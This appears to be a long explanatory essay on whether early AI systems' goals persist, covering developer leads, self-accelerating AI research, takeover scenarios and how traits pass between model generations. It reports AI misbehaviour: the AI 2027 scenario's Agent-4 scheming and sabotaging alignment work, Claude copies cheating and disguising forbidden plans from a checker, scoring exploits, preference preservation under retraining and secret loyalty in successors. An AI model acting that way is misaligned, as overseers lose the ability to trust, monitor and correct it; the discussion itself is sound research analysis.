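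Robert M found Claude much nicer to talk to than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but noticed no meaningful improvement in its behaviour when it wrote code. The participant who wanted to leave these choices to later people also thought the tasks companies use to make AI more capable affected Claude's behaviour far more than its constitution did. One author compared the constitution to Toyota's plan for a car and the training process to its factory. If the factory produces a car that doesn't match the plan, Toyota needs to fix the factory, but it still needs a good plan. The participant answered that training determines how an AI behaves, so discussing the plan separately has little practical use.

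## Whether one developer or system could pull far ahead

An AI company that trains its systems to refuse a general's illegal order has much more influence if the general cannot get equally good AI elsewhere. The effect of early AI goals therefore depends partly on how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals. Even a lead of a few months could decide who controls the world if AI systems improved fast enough in that time.

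### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Imagine that a rival reaches every level of capability four months after the leader. At any moment, the leader is ahead by whatever it has gained in the past four months. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

**ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)**

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, but about 400 times as capable if capability doubles every two weeks.

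| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | about 400 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | about 4,100 | about 70 million |

The length of the lead is an input to the formula, but faster progress may shorten it. Kokotajlo overlooked this in 2019, when he considered a future in which AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but goes 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a country 30 years ahead during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If so, a lead of four months to three years would be enough in the faster future. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

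Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of this argument in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If one project knows 20 ideas that its rival doesn't, and each learns ten ideas a month, the rival is two months behind. If more published research then lets both learn 100 ideas a month, the leader still knows 20 more, but the rival is only six days behind.

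He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate with their own engines, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration for both, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap becomes much smaller.

The 400-fold advantage in the table therefore requires the leader to speed up mainly through its own discoveries and to keep them secret. If everyone shares the discoveries that speed up progress, a rival that starts half as capable stays about half as capable, and its lag shrinks from four months to two weeks. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A company might reach that share by keeping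 its best AI researcher for its own use.

### Copying, suppliers and the meaning of a score

Rivals can also catch up by copying. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets better than an entire economy, especially for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb programme and still built its own bomb four years after the Americans did. But someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets a working system instead of instructions for building one. A company also has to sell products to make money, and its rivals can study them.

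Shared suppliers also limit some leads, because when a chip manufacturer makes a better chip, all its customers can buy it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think power will probably become concentrated in one company or country if AI rapidly improves only AI software. They expect many countries and industries to share in the growth if AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips.

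The ratio is also hard to interpret, because capability has no natural unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many test results, and treats each extra point as multiplying capability by about 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so on this scale it is about nine million times as capable. Yet Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. Their main result would be the same on a different scale, but a 400-fold lead in "capability" could mean a large practical advantage or a very small one.

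Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. A developer with a huge lead in those tasks might be no better than its rivals at running a port or negotiating with a parliament.

Even so, they warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. Kokotajlo imagines a company using AI to take over the United States government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting a war against it. Anyone who took control of a government this way would gain its existing army.

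### How close the leading developers are

The leading developers' public models are very close by at least one measure. The website Arena asks people to vote for the better of two AI models' answers, then uses the votes to give each model a chess-style rating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic first in March 2026 with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

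The top closed model led the best model that anyone could download by only 3.3%, although this was more than the 0.5% lead in August 2024. The size of the gap matters because many people and governments can download these models for free and, if they have enough computers to run them, stay this close to the leader.

These ratings could miss a large lead. Someone who asks two models for a lasagne recipe may like both answers equally, even if only one of the models could design a new vaccine. The ratings also cannot include systems that a company keeps private. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition, which would make their public products a poor guide to the systems they had.

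Two companies with equally good public models may also differ in how much computing power they can use on a single problem. James Tillman writes in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) that this difference has recently become more important. Early reasoning models improved with more time to think, but probably only up to the longest they had thought in training, while some newer ones seem to keep improving well beyond that point. Developers can then use an enormous amount of computing power on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, without having used as much on each of many practice problems.

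Tillman thinks companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. If it spreads, he expects the most impressive capabilities to advance much faster and companies to spend heavily on reaching particular goals first. Ruling out dangerous capabilities in a model would also become harder, because the tester might have far less computing power than the developer.

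### Whether AI progress sustains itself

A small lead is most likely to grow if AI systems speed up their own developer's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public AI tests cannot measure this effect, so the most direct evidence must come from inside the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

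These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people still have to check the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

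Company figures also need outside scrutiny. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. METR thought the company's survey of how staff used its models gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

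Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed one:

**return to research × increase in research per point × points from better algorithms > 1**

The first quantity is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year recently, so Cunningham and colleagues set this quantity to one, which means that 15% more research eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, so a 15% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about one point. The process therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by at least 15%, because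 the extra research then raises the score by another point.

The second quantity is the hardest to measure. If Claude made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive while its score rose by 16 points, each point increased their productivity by about 9%. One point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, which would lead to about 0.35 more, and so on, adding about 1.4 points in total before the effect died out. On these figures, AI speeds up its own development, but not by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

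The 9% is a rough average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest value could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They mention that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to its internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. They also say acceleration might fail for several reasons, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. In a 2025 forecasting study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median highly accurate forecaster gave an 8% chance.

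A burst of progress might also end soon after it began. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training. If a training run has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the second to almost nothing, the total falls by about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the first stage too.

In such a burst, a developer with a four-month lead might briefly be many times as capable as its rival. Once the leader reached the limit, the rival would start to catch up, and it would reach the same limit four months later. The leader would keep its advantage only if it had used those months to do something lasting, such as taking control of the chip supply.

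In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how large a burst might be after AI had automated all of AI research. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A four-month lead would be worth one year of progress at the old rate if three years of progress took one year, and a little over three if ten years did. Nobody knows how much military or political power either lead would give the leader.

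### "AI 2027": many generations in one company

A lead of a few months could span many AI generations. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI system to help build the next. In January 2027 it is training Agent-2, and by September it has Agent-4. It runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Research on algorithms goes about 50 times as fast as it would with people alone, and only the wait for experiments to run keeps it from going faster.

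OpenBrain's Chinese competitor has stolen Agent-2 and is only about two months behind. At 50 times the normal speed, two months amounts to more than eight years of research. The formula predicts this kind of lead when the leader's own systems produce most of its progress.

The systems' goals change from one generation to the next. Agent-2 mostly has the goals its developers intended. Agent-3 does not, but it doesn't scheme against the developers. Agent-4 does scheme against them, and researchers find signs that it has been sabotaging their alignment work. A committee then has to decide whether to keep using it.

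In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 later makes a deal with the Chinese AI, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee shuts down Agent-4, and the company builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. These successors remain under the control of a very small group of people.

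If events went this way, the retention rate would rise abruptly. Suppose that half of any deliberate change to a system's goals survives each handover until Agent-4, and that Agent-4 can align its successor and so passes on its goals perfectly. Three handovers separate Agent-1 from Agent-4, so only an eighth of a change to Agent-1's goals would last, while all of a change to Agent-4's would. MacAskill's doubt about early goals would therefore apply to Agent-1.

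Even so, it may be better to work on Agent-1 than to wait for Agent-4. Developers would have only a few weeks to change Agent-4's goals, and it would be good at hiding them. If they were a tenth as likely to succeed with Agent-4 as with Agent-1, they would do slightly better to work on Agent-1, even though most of the change would fade. In the leverage formula, the fall in *c* from Agent-1 to Agent-4 would outweigh the rise in *p*.

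Work on earlier systems could also have an effect that the retention rate does not include. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4 because people cannot read everything that its hundreds of thousands of copies write. If OpenBrain had made Agent-3 more honest, or better at explaining its suspicions, the committee might have received clearer evidence before the vote.

*AI 2027* is a story with invented numbers, so it does not show that a company could gain such a lead. In the story, though, the goals that last are those of the first system that can choose its successor's goals without being stopped.

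### Slow consolidation

One power could also become dominant over several years without a sudden leap. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, governments nationalise some of the leading AI companies or give them almost unlimited money. The companies use everyone else's published research but keep their own discoveries secret. The leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying reduce its lead to six months. By then, six months brings as much progress as 15 to 150 years did during the Industrial Revolution.

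Kokotajlo argued that leads of this size had mattered before. He applied the chess rating system to war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and he thought the strongest country had several times been 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But he was comparing countries at different dates. The great powers of the industrial era stayed close enough to keep one another in check, so the history is better evidence that a 30-year lead would be decisive than that anyone could get one.

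Rivals might also unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought they would find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. His later correction makes a long lead less likely whenever many projects contribute to progress. Christiano doubted that a company could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he accepted that a major country might. A country can combine its companies' research and keep foreigners from using it, so more of its progress is its own.

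A country might also turn a lead in one technology into a lasting advantage. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that capacity to lock rivals out of space. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, attacking them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but not use it.

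Consolidation could also happen because people keep asking a stronger party for help. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed several AI scenarios with Kokotajlo, compares this to European colonisation. A local leader who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for soldiers, and his opponent would then need a deal with the French. After enough of these bargains, Europeans controlled the country, even though everyone had seen it happening. Similarly, rival governments might each hand more of their armies and economies to AI systems they didn't fully trust. A group of AI systems, rather than any government, might then become dominant.

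For most of a slow consolidation, nobody would have the near-total control that makes a singleton's goals so important. But there might still be only a few different sets of goals. The blog suggests that between three and ten companies might be able to train the largest models, and that all copies of a company's model might share the same deepest values. If the companies had equal shares, each one's choice of goals would affect between a tenth and a third of the world's AI decisions, however many copies of its model were running.

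The first systems' goals would have to survive many handovers before one power became dominant. If consolidation took eight years and developers replaced their systems twice a year, there would be 16 handovers. At a retention rate of 0.9 per handover, about 19% of a change to the first systems would remain at the end. At 0.99, about 85% would. The dominant power might then secure its position for longer and longer periods, as in lock-in escape velocity, but it would be protecting the goals its leaders and AI systems had at that time.

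People would also have years to notice and correct mistakes. Early in such a transition, a misaligned AI could not expect to take over by itself, and the blog describes an amnesty that might tempt it to confess. Governments or companies would promise that any AI admitting to the wrong goals would get some of what it wanted, such as its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then question it, work out where its training had gone wrong, and withdraw the other copies. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would break the promise, and he thought someone important should set up a way to guarantee it in advance.

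The first systems could also affect which power became dominant, for instance by helping one country's chip industry catch up two years sooner. But their developers would struggle to predict which country would benefit most from an AI slightly more candid or cautious than rival systems.

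## Whether AI systems pass their goals to their successors

Whether an early goal lasts through 16 handovers or 50 depends on the retention rate, which nobody has measured. The rate could be high because developers train each new system to have the same goals as the last. Goals could also pass from the old system to the new one without anyone intending it. If AI systems build their own successors, they may try to pass on their goals deliberately, but they would then have the same problem developers have now: how to give a more capable system the goals they intend.

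### An alignment problem for machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a pure form of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The reference entry *Tiling agents* asks how the original agent can trust that all the later agents will keep goals like its own.

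Suppose an engineer approves a bridge only after proving, from a fixed book of rules, that it will stand. She wants to hire a much faster assistant who uses the same book. If she rechecks all his proofs, she gains little from his speed, so she wants to prove in advance that any bridge he proves safe really is safe. Since he uses her book, she would have to prove from the book that everything provable from it is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If the rules are consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, she can use them to prove "if this statement is provable from the rules, it is true" only for statements that are already provable from them. So she can still approve his bridges by checking each proof herself, but she can't prove in advance that all the bridges he later proves safe will be safe.

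She could give him a weaker book, one she can prove reliable using her own. His own assistant would then need a weaker book still, so each generation could prove less than the last, although the aim was to build something better. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in simple settings but left the problem open for agents that have to act on probabilities.

Today's AI systems act without waiting for proofs, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from building successors. A system could accept a small risk that its successor won't share its goals, as people do when they hire someone, but even a small risk compounds over many successors.

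Salib (2024) argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems might decline to improve themselves because alignment is difficult. He imagined a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the computers the old one runs on. Giving the new system the old one's goal may not help, because the two would be rivals if each gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself.

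A system might hope to avoid this by changing its own code instead of building a successor. Salib replied that the risk is the same. If the changes altered its goals, the new version would want to keep the new ones. The old version might try to stop just before its goals began to change, but to do that it would probably need to understand its own inner workings far better than anyone now understands an AI's.

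Salib argued that whether an AI system chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that a misaligned successor is dangerous, and aligning that successor. A system that can improve itself will do so if it cannot yet see the danger, or if it can already align its successor and so proceed safely. He thought most systems would see the danger before they could remove it, because people understand the danger and still have not solved alignment. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems. An arms race between them might push them to continue, but he thought they could cooperate more easily than people can to avoid one.

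Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster chips, are unlikely to change a system's goals. A system with a very simple goal might also find it easy to check that a successor shares it. And a system that does not care whether its goals survive has no reason to avoid building a successor that might not share them.

A larger problem for Salib's prediction is that AI systems do not yet decide whether to build their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported in April that the most advanced models were already contributing to the next ones, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. Salib was describing systems with their own goals and the power to refuse, so this does not refute him. But if one system refused, its developers could use another or do the work themselves.

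### Text that later systems learn from

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers use much less data to turn the base model into an assistant with particular manners and values. A new base model pretrained from scratch starts with random weights, so nothing carries over automatically from the old model's weights.

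An earlier system can still affect a new one in several ways. Its writing, or other people's writing about it, may be in the pretraining data. Developers may use its answers as examples for the new system, or have it grade the new system's answers. It may do some of the research and write some of the code. Developers may also reuse the document that specified how it should behave.

Sydney's reappearance in other companies' models was an accidental case of the first route. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the route deliberately in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly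 in one version's data and well in the other's. Existing AI models wrote these documents, which made up about 1% of the training data.

The researchers then asked each model two sets of questions, thousands in total, that offered a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written documents about situations like those in the first set, but not about those in the second.

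| Training data | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time on the first set, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The difference had shrunk but was still large.

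The effect of the bad examples was harder to predict. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. An early AI system that left behind a lot of alarming text could therefore sometimes make its successors behave better.

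These were small models answering simple questions, and the researchers did not use several of the post-training methods common at leading companies. They also chose the documents to have an effect, whereas the text an AI system produces in its ordinary work might contain very little about how AI should behave. Developers can also change the balance of examples late in training. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the model made bad choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% when they added examples throughout.

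Behaviour a model learned in pretraining can also return after developers train it to behave differently. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on a smaller number of bad examples. The models that had seen the most good examples behaved best at first, but their behaviour worsened fastest when they were trained on the bad ones. The decline then slowed as they approached the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

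One paper compares a model's pretraining and post-training to two springs joined end to end. When the pair is pulled, the stiff spring stretches a little and the weak one a lot. Pretraining is like the stiff spring because it uses far more data, so further training disturbs what the model learned there much less than what it learned in post-training. The paper's mathematical argument relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and its experiments do not test the effect through the whole process of making a model.

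Ji and colleagues followed individual models, not successive generations. But if later developers pretrain on similar text, each new model may start with similar tendencies and slip back towards them whenever the effect of its post-training weakens. Those tendencies would then help set the level to which successive generations revert. Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can move that level by changing the pretraining text.

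### Outputs that train or grade a successor

Developers often use distillation, in which they train one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that are not visible in the teacher's answers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeat the method with models that anyone can download. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats. When asked about its favourite animal, this student model often mentions cats more than it did before training.

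Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. The two models are like identical sound desks with hundreds of sliders, each affecting many sounds at once. Someone adjusts the first desk to make the drums louder, which also slightly changes the violins. A second person who copies only the violin change will tend to make the drums louder too. On a desk with different wiring, they could match the violins without affecting the drums. In the paper's experiments, traits did not pass between models that had started with different weights. If that were always true, no new base model would pick up its predecessor's traits this way.

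The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The student then mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers, up from 9%, but only when its standing instructions matched those used in training. Without any instructions, the figure was about 13%. They had used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

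Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on both points. They found the effect in a small model called Pythia even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, though it was usually much weaker. They measured the effect by counting how many students preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers did.

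| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
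| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The median gains in the table leave out all the students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. Some of the largest gains between different models came after very long training, which also made the students worse at predicting text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*).

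Skills seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count the letters in words answered ordinary requests. A student model trained on those answers also got better at counting letters. When both started as the same Qwen model, the student's accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points. When the student was a Nemotron model, its accuracy was 9.5%, almost the same as a control student's 9.3%.

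A company that builds several releases on one base model might therefore pass traits between them by accident, while switching to a new base model would remove most of the effect. Switching may help less when the old system grades the new one. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own text. At each word, the teacher assigned probabilities to every possible next word, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers removed text that mentioned the animal, but the student still picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

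Small Pythia models passed the preference to much larger ones this way, but picked up little from them. The transfer from small to large matters because a successor is usually more capable than the system that helps train it. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, found that a teacher can also pass on misaligned behaviour by scoring a student's own text, and that this had a stronger effect than having the student imitate the teacher's answers.

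A student model may inherit unexpected preferences from its teacher. Tang and colleagues found that training a teacher on first-person documents gave it a stronger preference than training it on third-person documents, but that the teacher then passed on less of that preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teachers with a favourite colour whose students become more likely to name a different, related colour. If goals behaved like this, testing an old system's goals would not be enough to predict what its successor would inherit.

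### Research, code and specifications

An AI system could affect its successor without the successor imitating it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and flattery. The copies read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers did not let the copies use their own answers, or those of any stronger model, as training data.

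Claude's best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, and they also worked on larger models and on tests that Claude had not seen. For deception, Anthropic says these methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the best human idea. This does not show that Claude is the better researcher, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while Claude tried many methods and kept the best.

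One part of the study comes closer to a real succession. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's score on an alignment test to 65%. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

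This shows that a model can help give a stronger one the behaviour that people ask for. It does not show that Sonnet 5's own goals passed to Opus 4.8, because people chose the test and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score. Its goals would matter more if it cheated or chose a method for reasons it did not disclose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their main experiments. In most of these, Claude retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system checking its work. None of the methods they reported as successful came from cheating.

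Honest mistakes could also spread. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI researchers with the same weights and training may make the same errors, and that the errors left after review will be the ones people are least likely to notice. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. If that approach had a hidden flaw, five copies of Claude checking one another might miss it. It could then last for many generations even though no system had it as a goal.

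The remaining way to pass on goals is through the written specification. A company can apply the same document to a model with a new base, a new design and no training data from its predecessor. It can also change a sentence and reverse a disposition that every earlier model had. A goal might therefore persist through the document even when nothing else is passed on, but only while the company keeps the wording and trains models that follow it.

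Developers may be getting better at overriding the values a base model starts with. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents each model's values as a point on a map and measures how far post-training moves it. The distance was less than 0.2 for two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and about 6 for one version of Llama 3.1. Distances on such a map are hard to interpret, so this does not mean post-training had 30 times as much effect. But if post-training is becoming more powerful, a model's values may depend less on accidental inheritance and more on its developers' current intentions.

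### Why nobody knows the retention rate

Tice and colleagues come closest to measuring a retention rate. On the first set of questions, the model that had read about well-behaved AI and the one that had read ordinary text differed by 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 afterwards. About 70% of the difference therefore remained, although the comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a test with an extra instruction to behave well. It also measures retention between two training stages of one model rather than between generations. A new generation would be pretrained on new data, and the developers might leave out the documents about well-behaved AI.

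The other experiments suggest that there is no single rate at which traits pass to successors. A liking for wolves may pass strongly between two copies of the same model and hardly at all to a model with a different base. A disposition written into the specification may survive many new base models and then disappear when a new chief executive rewrites the document. The rate for one trait may also be a poor guide to the rate for another. An AI's favourite animal has almost no effect on its work, so later training does not select against it. A tendency to refuse orders, however, could make a model less useful and give developers a reason to train the tendency out.

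Measurements of one handover would not be a safe guide to later ones. In a chain of generations, each student later becomes a teacher. Tang and colleagues found that passing on a preference and picking one up are separate abilities, and that some models are good at one and poor at the other. A preference could therefore pass easily from the first generation to the second but fail to reach the third.

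Small errors in measuring the retention rate also matter a great deal over many generations. Suppose an early choice makes a 30-point difference to how often models behave honestly. After one handover, 27 points of that difference would remain at a retention rate of 0.9, and 29.7 at a rate of 0.99. A slightly different set of questions might hide this 2.7-point gap, but the original difference would halve in about 7 generations at the lower rate and about 69 at the higher one.

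A direct test would need to follow at least two lines of models, one with the early change and one without, through many generations. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, though they were far smaller than the leading companies' models. At that rate, two lines of 50 generations each would take about two million hours. Researchers could use less computing time by repeatedly distilling very small models, but this would leave out most of what happens between real generations.

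Commercial releases do not reliably show whether goals pass from one model to the next either, because a company may change the data, design, specification and training methods at once when it replaces a model. If both models are honest, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the second inherited its honesty from the first or the company trained it to be honest separately.

### When AI systems choose their successors' goals

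In all these experiments, people decided what the next model should learn. Developers do the same for the models they release by choosing the data, the graders and the specification, and by deciding whether the result is good enough. A company that wants honest AI and knows how to produce it can make every generation honest, even if nothing passes from one model to the next. If the company stops wanting honest AI, even a strong tendency for models to inherit honesty may only delay the change.

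For now, how much of a goal carries over from one AI generation to the next depends mainly on how long people keep wanting it and how well they can train for it. So a lasting company policy or a widely copied training method may matter more than the character of one model.

This would change if AI systems chose their successors' goals. Suppose a company lets its current system write the next specification, pick the training data, do the grading and approve the final result. If a good trait weakened, no person would step in to restore it, so small losses could build up over many generations. But the system could also use each of these steps to preserve a trait deliberately. Tice and colleagues note that models sometimes act to preserve their preferences when developers retrain them, and a system with the same tendency might try to preserve those preferences in its successor. Whether it succeeded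 would depend on how well it had solved the problem of aligning its successor with itself.

The company might not notice when this change happened. People could still sign off on every release after they could no longer understand the work behind it. A system might then make most of the important choices while its developers remained formally in charge. In earlier work on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, Anthropic found that its automated researchers exploited the scoring in ways its staff had not anticipated, even though the task had a clear numerical score. A subtle change in a successor's values would be harder to notice, because no simple score measures values.

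A system in this position would not necessarily pass its own goals to its successor. In one of Tice and colleagues' test questions, a model has to design its successor's training. It can make the successor follow the developers' official specification, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The researchers count the first answer as aligned, even though the model's own preferences might then disappear. If successive systems all gave that answer and could carry it out, the retention rate would be close to one for the specification and could be close to zero for everything else about the systems.

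The first head teacher of the musical school would have a similar choice if she could appoint her own successor. She could choose someone who loves music as much as she does, or someone who will faithfully carry out the governors' written policy. The first approach preserves music for as long as each head judges candidates well. The second preserves whatever the governors wrote down, including their mistakes, but also lets the governors change their minds.

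## Whether competition decides what AI systems value

To shape the long-term future, an AI system's goals have to survive competition as well as each handover to a successor. Even a system that passed its goals perfectly to every successor could end up with no influence if systems with other goals grew faster.

### The selection argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined that some future beings would spend part of their resources on things they valued for their own sake, such as art, humour and friendship, while others would spend everything on gaining more resources and copying themselves. If these things did not help the first group compete, the second group would gradually replace it. Civilisation could become enormously productive and lose almost everything that made it worth having. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent this.

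Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) predicts that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies to give their systems different goals for different jobs, along with constraints such as "don't lie". He also expects less responsible companies to choose weaker constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law".

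An AI system with weaker constraints has more options. It may obey the law nearly all the time, but when it could gain by breaking the law unnoticed, it will do better than a system that never does. Companies will also relax their supervision to keep up with rivals. If an AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, its owner may simply tell it to plan the next campaign, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire people.

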